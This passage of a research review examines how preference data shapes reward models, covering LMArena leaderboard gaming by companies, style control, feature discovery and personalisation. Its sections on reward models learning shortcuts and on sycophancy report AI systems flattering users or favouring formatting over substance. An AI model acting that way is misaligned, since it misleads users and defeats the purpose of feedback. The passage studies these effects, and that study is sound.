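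The researchers then examined the reasons the two reward models gave for their correct verdicts. In one illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The better response is sympathetic and the worse one is clinical, but the reward model picks the better one because it has bullet points. On the PPE votes, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 62 per cent of its correct verdicts, compared with 37 per cent for Qwen3-14B. An assistant trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

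This is plausible, but a comparison of two reward models is weak evidence, and a written reason may not be what produced the verdict. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the other reasons matched them, so calling a reason "unsound" partly means that it differed from Gemini's.

### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts in reward models that output a single number. They trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different subsets of the same data, so that 20 copies trained on any given preference pair and 5 did not. If the copies that trained on a pair gave the person's choice a probability of 90 per cent and the others gave it 30 per cent, the difference of 60 percentage points measures how much the model memorised that pair.

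The researchers found that strong preferences were associated with more memorisation, whereas a sensible model would learn general rules for the easy pairs and memorise only the exceptions. The copies predicted strong preferences well when they had trained on those pairs, but on new pairs the strength of the preference made little difference to how well they predicted it. One likely cause is that, as described earlier, training can still reduce the loss on a pair the model already gets right by widening the gap. The margin in the PRISM training may have added to this, but the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the data recorded no strength of preference.

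The reward models also learned quirks of how the datasets were made. In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each response. The reward models never received the language models' names, but they could apparently recognise their styles and favoured the styles of popular ones. In Community Alignment, the reward models did badly on new pairs from the least educated group of users. The researchers found no difference in that group's English or choice of topics, but nearly all of its members had been recruited in a second round.

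On new pairs, the models relied too heavily on length and compliance, predicting that people would choose the longer response or the one that did what the user asked. They had to memorise the training cases where someone preferred a short answer or a refusal.

These results come from a model with 1 billion parameters, though a less extensive test with 3 billion found much the same. The researchers also deliberately trained for three passes through the data, even though accuracy on new pairs was best after one. Commercial reward models may memorise less. But the findings show why splitting data by user isn't enough. A reward model that favours a popular model's style will still look accurate if that model's answers are in the test set. Keeping all responses from some language models out of training would reveal the problem.

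### The dispute over LMArena

A test also becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose among many candidates. Singh and colleagues accused LMArena of allowing this. They found that a few companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site and could withhold the results of all but one. Meta tested 27 such versions there before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

Every score contains some random error, so the highest of several scores is usually too high. Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what Singh and colleagues' results imply. On average, the highest score will be about 15 points above the true value, or about 20 points above it with 27 copies.

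The researchers tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a model from Cohere, which employs several of them and competes on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' scores were within the expected margin of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from this kind of error. LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated gains of 50 to 100 points, which depended on how much they assumed the versions differed. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning about 52 per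 cent of votes against an equal model. It also pointed out that new votes would gradually remove the advantage.

LMArena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It promised that when a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes.

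New votes correct random error, but they don't stop companies from choosing or training a version to suit LMArena's visitors. The software developer Simon Willison criticised LMArena's first reply for ignoring this incentive. LMArena later responded that helping companies find their best models is good. That is true if the visitors' preferences match those of the people who will use the model.

Meta optimised a version of Llama 4 for those visitors. It advertised a score of 1,417 for this "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, which *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports reached second place. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's matches and said Meta should have made clearer that this version was customised for human preference. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the version's answers were consistently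 longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

LMArena then tested the version of Maverick that Meta had released. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that this version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More votes on the experimental version could not have revealed this, because they would only have measured more precisely how much visitors liked a different model.

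## Finding which features of a response win approval

LMArena's visitors liked the experimental version of Maverick, but their votes don't show whether they liked its length, formatting, emoticons or content. To find out, researchers compare the two responses in each pair on response features, which are describable properties such as length or politeness. They then check how well differences in these features predict which response people choose.

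### Adjusting for length

The simplest tool is logistic regression. It works like the Bradley–Terry model, except that the gap between two responses is a weighted sum of their differences on named features. Software fits the weights the same way it fits Bradley–Terry scores. The sum is the log-odds that the first response wins, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing.

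Suppose a model wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, so its log-odds of winning are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Its answers are one standard deviation longer than its opponents', and a regression on votes for many models estimates that each standard deviation of extra length adds 0.30 to the log-odds. Subtracting 0.30 leaves 0.11, which means that at equal length the model would win only about 53 per cent of comparisons.

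The weight of 0.30 has to be estimated from comparisons in which the gap in length varies. If this model's answers were always exactly one standard deviation longer, we couldn't tell from its own votes whether it was a strong model whose length made no difference or a mediocre one whose length people loved.

### Style control on LMArena

LMArena introduced this kind of adjustment in August 2024 under the name "style control". Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe adding style features to the Bradley–Terry regression that produces the leaderboard:

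P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*strength of A* − *strength of B* + *w* × *style difference*))).

The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style weights (*w*) together. The style features are an answer's length and how many headings, lists and bold passages it has. For length, the regression uses the difference between the two answers' word counts divided by their sum, because 20 extra words matter more in a short answer. Answers of 500 and 520 words differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 20 and 40 words differ by 0.33.

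After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose in the ranking. Length had by far the largest weight.

In April 2025 the site, now called Arena, also began adjusting its ranking for the number of emojis in an answer and the answer's tone, as classified by a Gemini model. The experimental Maverick and Grok-3 both dropped in the adjusted ranking. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent of the time. But very negative answers also beat negative ones 65 per cent of the time, probably because some visitors wanted harsh answers to prompts like "Roast me".

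Style control assumes that a feature has the same weight whatever the user asked for. The roast prompts show a weakness in this assumption, because a single weight for harshness averages over people who requested an insult and people who wanted help with a spreadsheet.

A more serious assumption is that nothing else people value correlates with the style features. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which can make it both longer and better. The regression doesn't measure explanation, so it attributes the votes won by explanation to length, and the adjusted ranking then penalises models for explaining things. Conversely, if models ramble when they don't know the answer, the regression will underestimate how much people like length in itself.

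A ranking adjusted for style therefore still reflects more than substance. It is useful as a warning: a model that falls ten places after the adjustment may have won its votes through padding, and someone should read its answers to check. Developers who only want to predict votes should use the unadjusted ranking, because style also affects how visitors vote.

### Other features chosen in advance

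The same method works with any feature that software can measure. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) investigated whether people reward language that keeps arguments civil. They ran PRISM's responses through Google's Perspective API, which estimates how likely a comment is to show qualities such as reasoning, compassion, curiosity, personal storytelling or toxicity. They used these estimates to predict each response's score and, separately, whether that score was the highest among the responses on offer.

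The researchers combined reasoning and nuance into one feature because the two tended to occur together, and this feature was the strongest predictor of both outcomes. A response with a ten percentage point higher probability of showing it had about 11 per cent higher odds of coming top. (The paper gives 18 per cent, which is a tenth of the effect of going from 0 to 100, but effects on odds compound.) Responses with personal stories did worse on both outcomes, perhaps because people know that an assistant has no personal experiences.

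Toxic responses scored lower on average, but in conversations about controversial topics they had better odds of ranking first. This could happen if toxic responses divide people. Suppose half of users give a rude answer 90 and the other half give it 10, while everyone gives two polite answers about 60. The rude answer has the lowest average, but it ranks first half the time, and each polite answer ranks first only about a quarter of the time. Kyrychenko and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it shows why a developer who keeps only the top-ranked response could conclude that users prefer rude answers.

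### Discovering features without a list

A regression on a fixed list of features can only test the features on that list. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al.) describes a method for generating the list from the data.

The method starts with an embedding model, which converts each response into 1,536 numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's captures how the two differ, but people can't interpret the resulting numbers.

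The researchers then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that summarises each difference using only a few features and reconstructs the original numbers from that summary. About four of its 32 features are active for a typical pair. This restriction makes each feature more likely to capture a recognisable contrast, such as one response using emojis and the other not. A feature's value is positive if the first response has more of the property and negative if the second does.

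Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values for a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times per feature, with different pairs each time. To check the descriptions, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits each description better. The researchers keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if the correlation could easily be due to chance.

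On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed this fidelity check. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, only about five passed. Even with the autoencoder, the average correlation was only 0.33, so the descriptions are rough labels. The researchers advise looking at the underlying pairs before relying on a description.

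Only the last step uses people's choices. For each feature, a logistic regression predicts the choice from the feature's value and the difference in length. If a feature's weight is 0.30, an increase of one standard deviation in that feature multiplies a response's odds of winning by exp(0.30), or about 1.35, at equal length.

Across five datasets, the features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model and 0.5 for guessing. The features thus achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but the share ranged from 93 per cent on LMArena to 30 per cent on HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset. Once questions with objectively correct answers are removed, a few describable differences between responses account for nearly everything the reward model could predict about LMArena votes. One possible reason for the low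 share on HH-RLHF is that the features describe only the responses, so they can't capture whether a response suits its prompt.

The features also partly match the reasons people give. Some Community Alignment participants explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. In 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned at least one of the features active for that pair. It also judged that 33.3 per cent mentioned at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features. This suggests that the judge was lenient, so the 27-point gap is better evidence of a match than the 60.4 per cent alone.

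### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues define a dataset's measurable preferences as the features that differ between the responses in its pairs, and its expressed preferences as the features that predict which response people chose. If a feature is missing from the expressed preferences, people may not care about it, or they may have had little chance to choose it, as with long answers in PRISM.

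PRISM and Community Alignment both asked participants to start conversations about their values, but the responses in PRISM differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content, such as whether they gave practical steps or advice about mindset. This is probably because PRISM used many models, while Community Alignment prompted a single model to give varied answers. A developer can check which kinds of variation a dataset lacks before paying anyone to label it, because the autoencoder needs only the responses.

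The expressed preferences differ greatly between datasets. The Reddit data in the table are comments by people, with upvotes in place of choices.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Difference in win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
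| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 points |

People in every dataset tended to prefer direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Other preferences reverse between datasets, such as jokes, which do well on Reddit and LMArena but badly in HH-RLHF. Developers often train reward models on a mixture of such datasets, which gives the models contradictory labels without any indication of which dataset each label came from.

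The result on refusals is the most worrying. Movva and colleagues examined the LMArena pairs with the highest values for this feature. One model had usually been right to refuse a toxic request, but visitors overwhelmingly chose the other model's response, which was often unsafe. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent (guessing would score 25), and its accuracy on the other questions did not clearly change.

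Only the labels differed between the two versions, so this is good evidence that the original votes were making the reward model unsafe. But the reversed labels record the researchers' judgement that a preference for harmful answers shouldn't count, rather than what visitors chose. Using them is reasonable for training an assistant but wrong for predicting votes. Reversing the labels also affects leaderboard rankings, with 16 of 30 models moving by at least 50 points on LMArena's scale and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gaining 112.

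### Principles that reproduce the labels

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) also look for features without starting from a list, but they do it by prompting language models. In constitutional AI, developers write principles, and a language model uses them to judge responses. Findeis and colleagues start with the judgements and search for principles that would reproduce them.

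A language model reads one labelled pair at a time and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite response. Software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs, voting for one response or marking the rule irrelevant. The researchers rank the rules by correct votes minus wrong ones, and the best few become the "constitution". To test it, the researchers give it to a language model and count how many of the original labels the model reproduces.

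A high number of matched labels can be misleading, because the language model may already favour the responses people prefer. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of human choices, GPT-4o matched about as many labels without a constitution as with one. The researchers therefore repeated the test with every label reversed, so that GPT-4o's usual choices would be wrong. It then matched 27 per cent of the labels without a constitution and 66 per cent with one, so the constitution must have carried information about the labels.

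A weak but common feature can matter as much as a stronger, rarer one. On LMArena, a rule that picked the "overly lengthy" response applied to 97 of every 100 pairs. It matched visitors' choice in about 55 and was wrong in about 42, a net gain of about 14 after rounding. A rule that picked responses with numbered lists was right more often when it applied, but it applied to fewer than half of the pairs, for a net gain of about 11. A rule that picked vague responses was wrong 73 per cent of the time, so LMArena's visitors evidently dislike vagueness.

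Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI, the older method, missed the preferences for formatting and unsafe content in LMArena, and its principles tended to be general, such as answering the question with specifics. However, Movva and colleagues were testing their own method, and counting significant features favours narrow features that don't overlap. When they put both sets into one regression, each still contributed significant features, so there is a case for using both methods.

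### Why these weights are only associations

None of these results shows that a feature caused anyone's choice. In the earlier example of people who always chose the more accurate response, length predicted their choices only because accurate responses were usually longer. Including accuracy in the regression would correct this, but only if someone had measured it.

The sustainability result in the table is a real example. Community Alignment's participants apparently rejected answers about sustainability because they were irrelevant, rather than out of dislike for environmentalism. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability generally had nothing to do with the user's question, and three-quarters of the participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise the topic, even when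 a user asks how to make her house greener.

Developers can still treat an association as a warning about what a reward model might learn. But to find out what people like, researchers have to change the feature themselves.

### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied how length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user affect approval. They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add one of these features and change as little else as possible. Because any rewrite by GPT-4o can also introduce accidental changes, such as smoother phrasing, they had it rewrite the result to remove the feature. They then compared the two rewrites with each other instead of comparing the first with the original.

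Each feature had 100 such pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. Four reward models and three general-purpose language models then judged the same pairs.

People chose the longer version in 34 per cent of pairs, but the reward models scored it higher in 60 per cent. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 21 and 48 per cent. When the versions differed in their use of lists, the reward models scored the more structured one higher in about 90 per cent of pairs, and people chose it about as often. The association between formatting and approval therefore seems to reflect something people like, at least for short questions like those in this experiment.

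Longer answers tend to win on LMArena. The result for length may differ here because GPT-4o was told to make the response longer and change nothing else, which was likely to produce padding. Longer answers on LMArena often contain more information, so visitors could value the information and still dislike padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues' paid participants also had to justify each choice in writing, which probably made them read more closely than LMArena's visitors do. Asking LMArena's visitors to judge the same edited pairs would help separate these explanations.

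The jargon result shows how a reward model can learn a preference that people don't have. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one response contained jargon, that response won 54 per cent of the time. Jargon may have been more common in expert answers, which people preferred for other reasons. When the edits isolated the effect of jargon, people mostly rejected the response containing it, but the reward models chose that response nearly half the time.

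The findings on vagueness are less secure. The questions needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers, who knew what the experiment was about, judged those pairs themselves. The reward models scored the vaguer version higher in about 61 per cent of pairs, and their rankings differed from the researchers' majority judgement in more than half.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They took ordinary preference pairs, added an unwanted feature to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on these pairs. The models then chose the response with the feature less often, by 26 percentage points for jargon, 30 for vagueness and 15 for length, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. But they didn't clearly agree with people more about length or lists. Disagreement with the human majority fell by only 3 points for length, well within the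 margin of error, and rose from 13 to 17 per cent for lists, which could also be chance. People like lists, so training a model to avoid them makes little sense anyway.

### Agreement with the user

The owner of the dog-grooming business preferred praise to an accurate criticism, and developers would like to know how common such choices are. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. The paper is still a standard citation for the claim that training on preference data makes assistants sycophantic.

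Later results are more mixed. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose the more agreeable version in only about half of the pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues measured 84 features of responses in PRISM and Community Alignment, including three kinds of sycophancy, and found that the sycophancy features did little to explain which pairs their reward models predicted correctly. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment's participants favoured optimistic answers that left out criticism, whereas Reddit users favoured answers that stressed harms and drawbacks. Whether people prefer agreement seems to depend heavily on who is choosing and what they asked.

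The even split in the editing experiment could mean that people are indifferent to an agreeable tone or that some like it and others dislike it. Agreement among the raters doesn't show which is true. It averaged 74 per cent, and three people choosing at random between two options would average 75 on the same measure, so there was little sign that the raters shared a view about which pairs were better with the agreeable tone. For the same reason, errors by the reward models can't fully explain their disagreement with the majority on 41 per cent of these pairs.

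The experiment also tested only mild sycophancy. GPT-4o's instructions were to validate the user's perspective and mirror her language without overdoing it. In the dog-grooming example, this edit might add a sentence admiring her ambition to a response that still told her the plan wasn't financially viable. Even if people were indifferent to that sentence, they might still prefer a response that left out the financial problem. Testing whether they do requires pairs in which one response agrees with a user's mistake and the other corrects it.

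LLM judges chose the more agreeable version in about 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, much more often than people did. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. A developer who replaces human raters with an LLM judge could therefore end up with a more flattering assistant than human ratings would have produced.

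## What people say they want, and how much they differ

The last section described average preferences, which researchers inferred from many people's choices. Developers can also ask people directly what they want from an assistant. The answers only partly match people's choices, and some people want the opposite of what others want.

### What people ask for in their own words

Before PRISM's participants talked to any models, they wrote two to five sentences telling an imaginary AI model how to behave. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, one researcher coded all 1,500 answers using a list of values adapted from an existing framework. She marked whether each person wanted a value, rejected it or had mixed feelings about it. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent. Kindness and support came next at 23 per cent, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22 per cent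 each.

These percentages depend on the coder. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two coders' agreement was only 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model that coded every answer agreed with the first coder about as well as the second person did, but it found more values overall. The first coder had seen the model's results before she did the full coding.

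The percentages also depend on what came to mind when people answered. Answers averaged 40 words, and people may not ask for things they take for granted. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports that when participants in the same survey used sliders to rate how important various attributes were to them, being factual and informative averaged 89 out of 100. Many of the people who didn't mention truthfulness must therefore have thought it important.

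People also meant different things by truthfulness. Most used only words like "factual" or "accurate". Among those who gave more detail, some wanted to hear all sides so they could make up their own minds, some reliable sources or expert consensus, and some facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. The paper concludes that a single reward model is unlikely to capture these differences. This is a reasonable concern for contested subjects. For example, one PRISM participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the factually correct replies as propaganda. On uncontested questions, such as the boiling point of water, a correct answer would satisfy all of these people.

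Other requests conflict. About 15 per cent of participants mentioned whether an AI should seem human, and of these, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent did not. About 11 per cent mentioned safety restrictions, and of these, 65 per cent supported them and 23 per cent opposed them. People also often attached conditions that a choice between two responses doesn't record, such as avoiding aggressive language unless the user asks for it.

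Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries, who had accepted an invitation sent to everyone with an account. Claude conducted the interviews, and classifiers built on Claude sorted the answers. When asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, 19 per cent mainly wanted to do better and more meaningful work. About 14 per cent mainly wanted personal growth or wellbeing, and about 14 per cent wanted help with managing daily life. The most common worry, at 27 per cent, was that AI is unreliable. The interviewees already used Claude and agreed to be interviewed by it, so they probably like AI more than most people do.

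The interviews are useful mainly for deciding what benefit to measure. They were about people's lives rather than individual responses, so they would hardly help a developer predict which draft of a cover letter someone will choose. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked why it mattered to them, they gave reasons such as spending more time with their families. A study that counted only the emails an assistant helped them write would miss what they cared about.

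### Whether stated priorities match ratings

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compares what 1,396 PRISM participants said they wanted with how they rated 29,347 responses. The participants had rated the importance of seven attributes: being factual, helpful, safe, creative and well written, covering several viewpoints, and reflecting their own values. Software measured 12 features of each response. Seven were meant to match the attributes; for example, the number of cautionary phrases was the measure for safety. The other five, including length, were properties the survey hadn't asked about.

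The analysis compared responses that the same person had rated for the same prompt, and adjusted for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen. Length had the strongest association with ratings. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale. The figure was 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt and −2.14 for language typical of refusals.

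PRISM's word limit kept answers short, with a median of 57 words, so this shows only that people preferred the longer ones among them. As on LMArena, the longer answers may also have contained more information.

The study then tested whether people who gave an attribute a high priority also rewarded it more in their ratings. When the study measured each attribute with the text features designed to match it, a person's priorities made almost no difference. The average effect was 0.08 rating points, which could easily be chance. The effect rose to 0.42 points when the study measured each attribute with all 12 features combined, weighted to match how other participants had perceived responses.

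The effect was largest, though still small at 0.93 points on a 100-point scale, when the study ignored the text and used the model's reputation, meaning how highly other participants had rated that model's responses for the attribute. For instance, people who prioritised creativity tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. Some models having a good reputation for everything doesn't fully explain this, because the average effect was −0.06 when the study paired each priority with the reputation for a different attribute.

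Participants wrote comments after each conversation. Those who more often asked for shorter answers in their comments on other conversations rewarded length less in their ratings. This held even when the study used only comments from earlier conversations. By contrast, the relative priorities people gave the seven attributes had no detectable connection with how much they rewarded length.

These results call for caution because the rules for finding these requests missed about four-fifths of them, and some of the matches were false positives. People's comments on a conversation also had no clear connection with the weight they gave length in that conversation, which is odd if the comments simply express a taste for longer or shorter answers.

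### Why stated priorities may not match

People may not know what drives their judgements, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because their priorities did match their ratings when the study measured attributes by the models' reputations. The survey also didn't ask about length, so people's failure to mention it doesn't show that they were unaware of its influence.

The reasons people gave for their choices fit this explanation somewhat better. These reasons were closely related to how people said they perceived the chosen response, but only weakly related to its measured features. People may have chosen first and worked out their reasons afterwards. But they gave the reasons and perceptions at the same time and in similar wording, which would also make the two agree.

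Poor measurement more convincingly explains why the text features failed. The study measured how factual and informative a response was by counting numbers and capitalised words, and this count was almost unrelated to whether participants found the response factual. A response full of dates and names can be wrong, so this result is better evidence about the measure than about the participants. However, a model's reputation averages many people's opinions, which reduces random error, so the measures could differ partly because reputation is more reliable.

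People gave length more weight when they had written a long prompt or were discussing a controversial topic. For most features, the weight varied at least as much between conversations as between people. Someone may want plenty of detail about a medical diagnosis and very little in a recipe, so a single slider setting can't suit both.

Measurement and context seem to explain most of the mismatch, but the evidence comes from one dataset, and the researchers only decided to compare the three measures after they had written their analysis plan. In a better test, researchers would ask people about specific properties, such as length, and then show them responses that vary one property at a time. Until then, developers who want to know how long answers should be would do better to ask people about length than about how important it is for answers to be "helpful".

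### How much personal information improves prediction

The study's basic pooled model, a preference model fitted to everyone's feedback together, ranked 65.8 per cent of response pairs in the same order as participants' ratings did. The researchers then tried adding information about the person or improving the model.

| Change to the basic pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
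| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 |
| Add feature weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add stated priorities, linked to models' reputations | +0.02 |
| Add requests from the person's other comments | +0.13 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Extra information can reduce accuracy because a model may learn accidental patterns that don't hold for new people. The more flexible model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and could learn, for example, that extra length helps only up to a point. It gained more than eight times as much as the best use of personal information. Developers should therefore compare any personalised model with a strong pooled one.

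People differ in how much they favour long answers, even though personal information brought only small gains. On a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9 per cent of people tend to rate shorter answers higher.

A developer could know that about one user in eleven prefers short answers without being able to identify any of them, because there is too little data on each person. Participants had a median of six conversations. When the researchers estimated people's feature weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations showed that correlations this low are to be expected with so little data, even when people really do differ.

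### Demographics and judging style

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* suggests that knowing someone's demographic group does little to help predict their judgements. In the study, 23,707 people in the UK and US each talked to pairs of unnamed models. They compared the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the interaction went, and trust, and then chose an overall winner. Prolific sells data from human participants to researchers and AI developers, so it benefits commercially if human judgements are hard to replace.

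Prolific's models predicted about 66 per cent of overall choices from the conversations, and including a person's past reasoning changed this by about one percentage point. Prolific calls 66 per cent a ceiling and suggests it is connected to another result, that a single factor explains 65 per cent of the variance in people's ratings. The similarity between the two percentages is weak evidence of a connection, because guessing would get 50 per cent of choices right but explain none of the variance. Prolific acknowledges that it has not tested whether people would repeat their choices, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 34 per cent is predictable.

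The project found that people differ in how they reach a decision. In about 42 per cent of votes, the model people chose was better on every dimension, or tied on one and better on the rest. In 41 per cent, it was better on some dimensions and tied on two or more. In 17 per cent, people chose a model they had judged worse on at least one dimension. Prolific sorted votes into more detailed patterns and found that people repeated their own patterns about 2.7 times as often as expected by chance.

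These judging styles were almost unrelated to age, country, education and ethnicity. The association was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. (Prolific's summary says that demographics explain about 1 per cent of how people judge, but the figure of 1 per cent in the body of the report concerns how much people write in their comments.)

Prolific also reports that a model's share of wins can differ by 25 to 40 percentage points between judging styles, far more than between demographic groups. This comparison favors judging style, because Prolific infers a person's style from the same ratings that record the choice, but knows their age beforehand. Prolific accepts that judging style describes a vote and can't yet predict one. It plans to test whether psychological questionnaires can predict how readily people pick a winner instead of calling a tie, and how they weigh the four dimensions. It doesn't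 necessarily expect the questionnaires to improve predictions of which model wins.

Demographic differences can still affect a ranking. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the US than in the UK. Such gaps can arise even when knowing someone's country barely helps predict their choice. If 51 per cent of Americans and 49 per cent of Britons preferred model A to model B, A would rank above B in the US and below it in the UK.

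### What a pooled model does with disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but is missing from the data a model receives, such as a user's wish for a human-like assistant. A model trained on many people's pooled choices has to average over such differences, and the average can be surprising.

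Suppose a user tells an assistant that she failed her driving test. Response X is warm and chatty, Y is polite and plain, and Z is curt. Sixty per cent of people like a human-like assistant and rank the responses X, Y, Z. The other 40 per cent dislike an assistant that pretends to be their friend and rank them Y, Z, X. The table shows how often each response wins if everyone judges every pair.

| Response | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average win rate |
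|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (warm) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y (plain) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z (curt) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

X beats every other response head-to-head, with 60 per cent of the votes each time. But Y has the highest average win rate, and a Bradley–Terry model gives Y the highest score. Training stops changing the scores when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so if all pairs appear equally often, a response with more wins must have a higher score. Ranking responses by their average win rate is equivalent to a voting method called the Borda count.

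The fitted model predicts that about 58 per cent of people will choose Y over X, but only 40 per cent do. More labels won't correct this, because no set of three scores can reproduce all the win rates in the table.

Y might well be the best response to give everyone, because it is everybody's first or second choice, whereas 40 per cent of people rank X last. But the developer never decided to favour compromise over the majority's first choice, and the result depends on which responses were in the data. If people had compared only X and Y, X would have scored higher. Adding Z, which everyone considers worse than Y, puts Y ahead of X.

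A model can instead predict a range of scores for each response. A wide range shows the developer that people disagree. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that this method works without identifying users but can't adapt responses to each of them. If the developer knew which group a user belonged to, the assistant could give X to the 60 per cent and Y to the 40 per cent, and everyone would get their first choice.

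### Ways to personalise

The most transparent method is to learn a separate weight for each person on a named feature. Movva and colleagues tried this with the Community Alignment dataset, in which some participants had rated many conversations. Participants differed most over whether a response should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs.

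The researchers first fitted a general model to the participants who had rated the fewest conversations. For each of the others, they started from the general weight on paragraphs and adjusted it to fit that person's choices. With little data, the weight stays close to the general one, so one or two choices don't change it much. After 16 conversations, adjusting this one weight had improved AUC on new conversations by 1.1 per cent. When the researchers had only a few conversations per person, they learned the person's preference faster by picking conversations whose responses differed most in their use of paragraphs.

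The gain is small, but learning individual feature weights from PRISM had not improved ranking. Movva and colleagues may have succeeded because they adjusted only the feature on which people differed most and had data on more choices per person.

A developer can also represent each user as a set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model's output fits that person's choices. The developer doesn't have to name the relevant features in advance, but the numbers are hard to interpret. Kirk and colleagues tested a version in which each user has ten learned vectors, which the language model processes before the prompt as if they were ten extra words. Each user's vectors are a mixture of components that all users share, so the model can apply what it learns from one person to others with similar tastes. The model also learns vectors for a generic user, which it uses for people it has no data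 on.

The third method is to describe the user in the prompt, as assistants with custom instructions or a memory of past conversations do. Users can read this description and correct it. But if it contains only demographic facts, such as that the user is a 34-year-old woman who works full-time, the language model's prediction of what she would like to read is a guess.

### Testing personalised models on the same people

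Kirk and colleagues tested learned representations and profiles on the people whose data they had used. About two years after the original study, they recruited 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries again. Each person talked to four assistants without knowing which was which:

- an unmodified version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters;
- the same model after further training on all the PRISM preferences pooled together;
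- a version that also learned a representation of each user;
- an unmodified Llama model, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, that had a profile of the user in its prompt.

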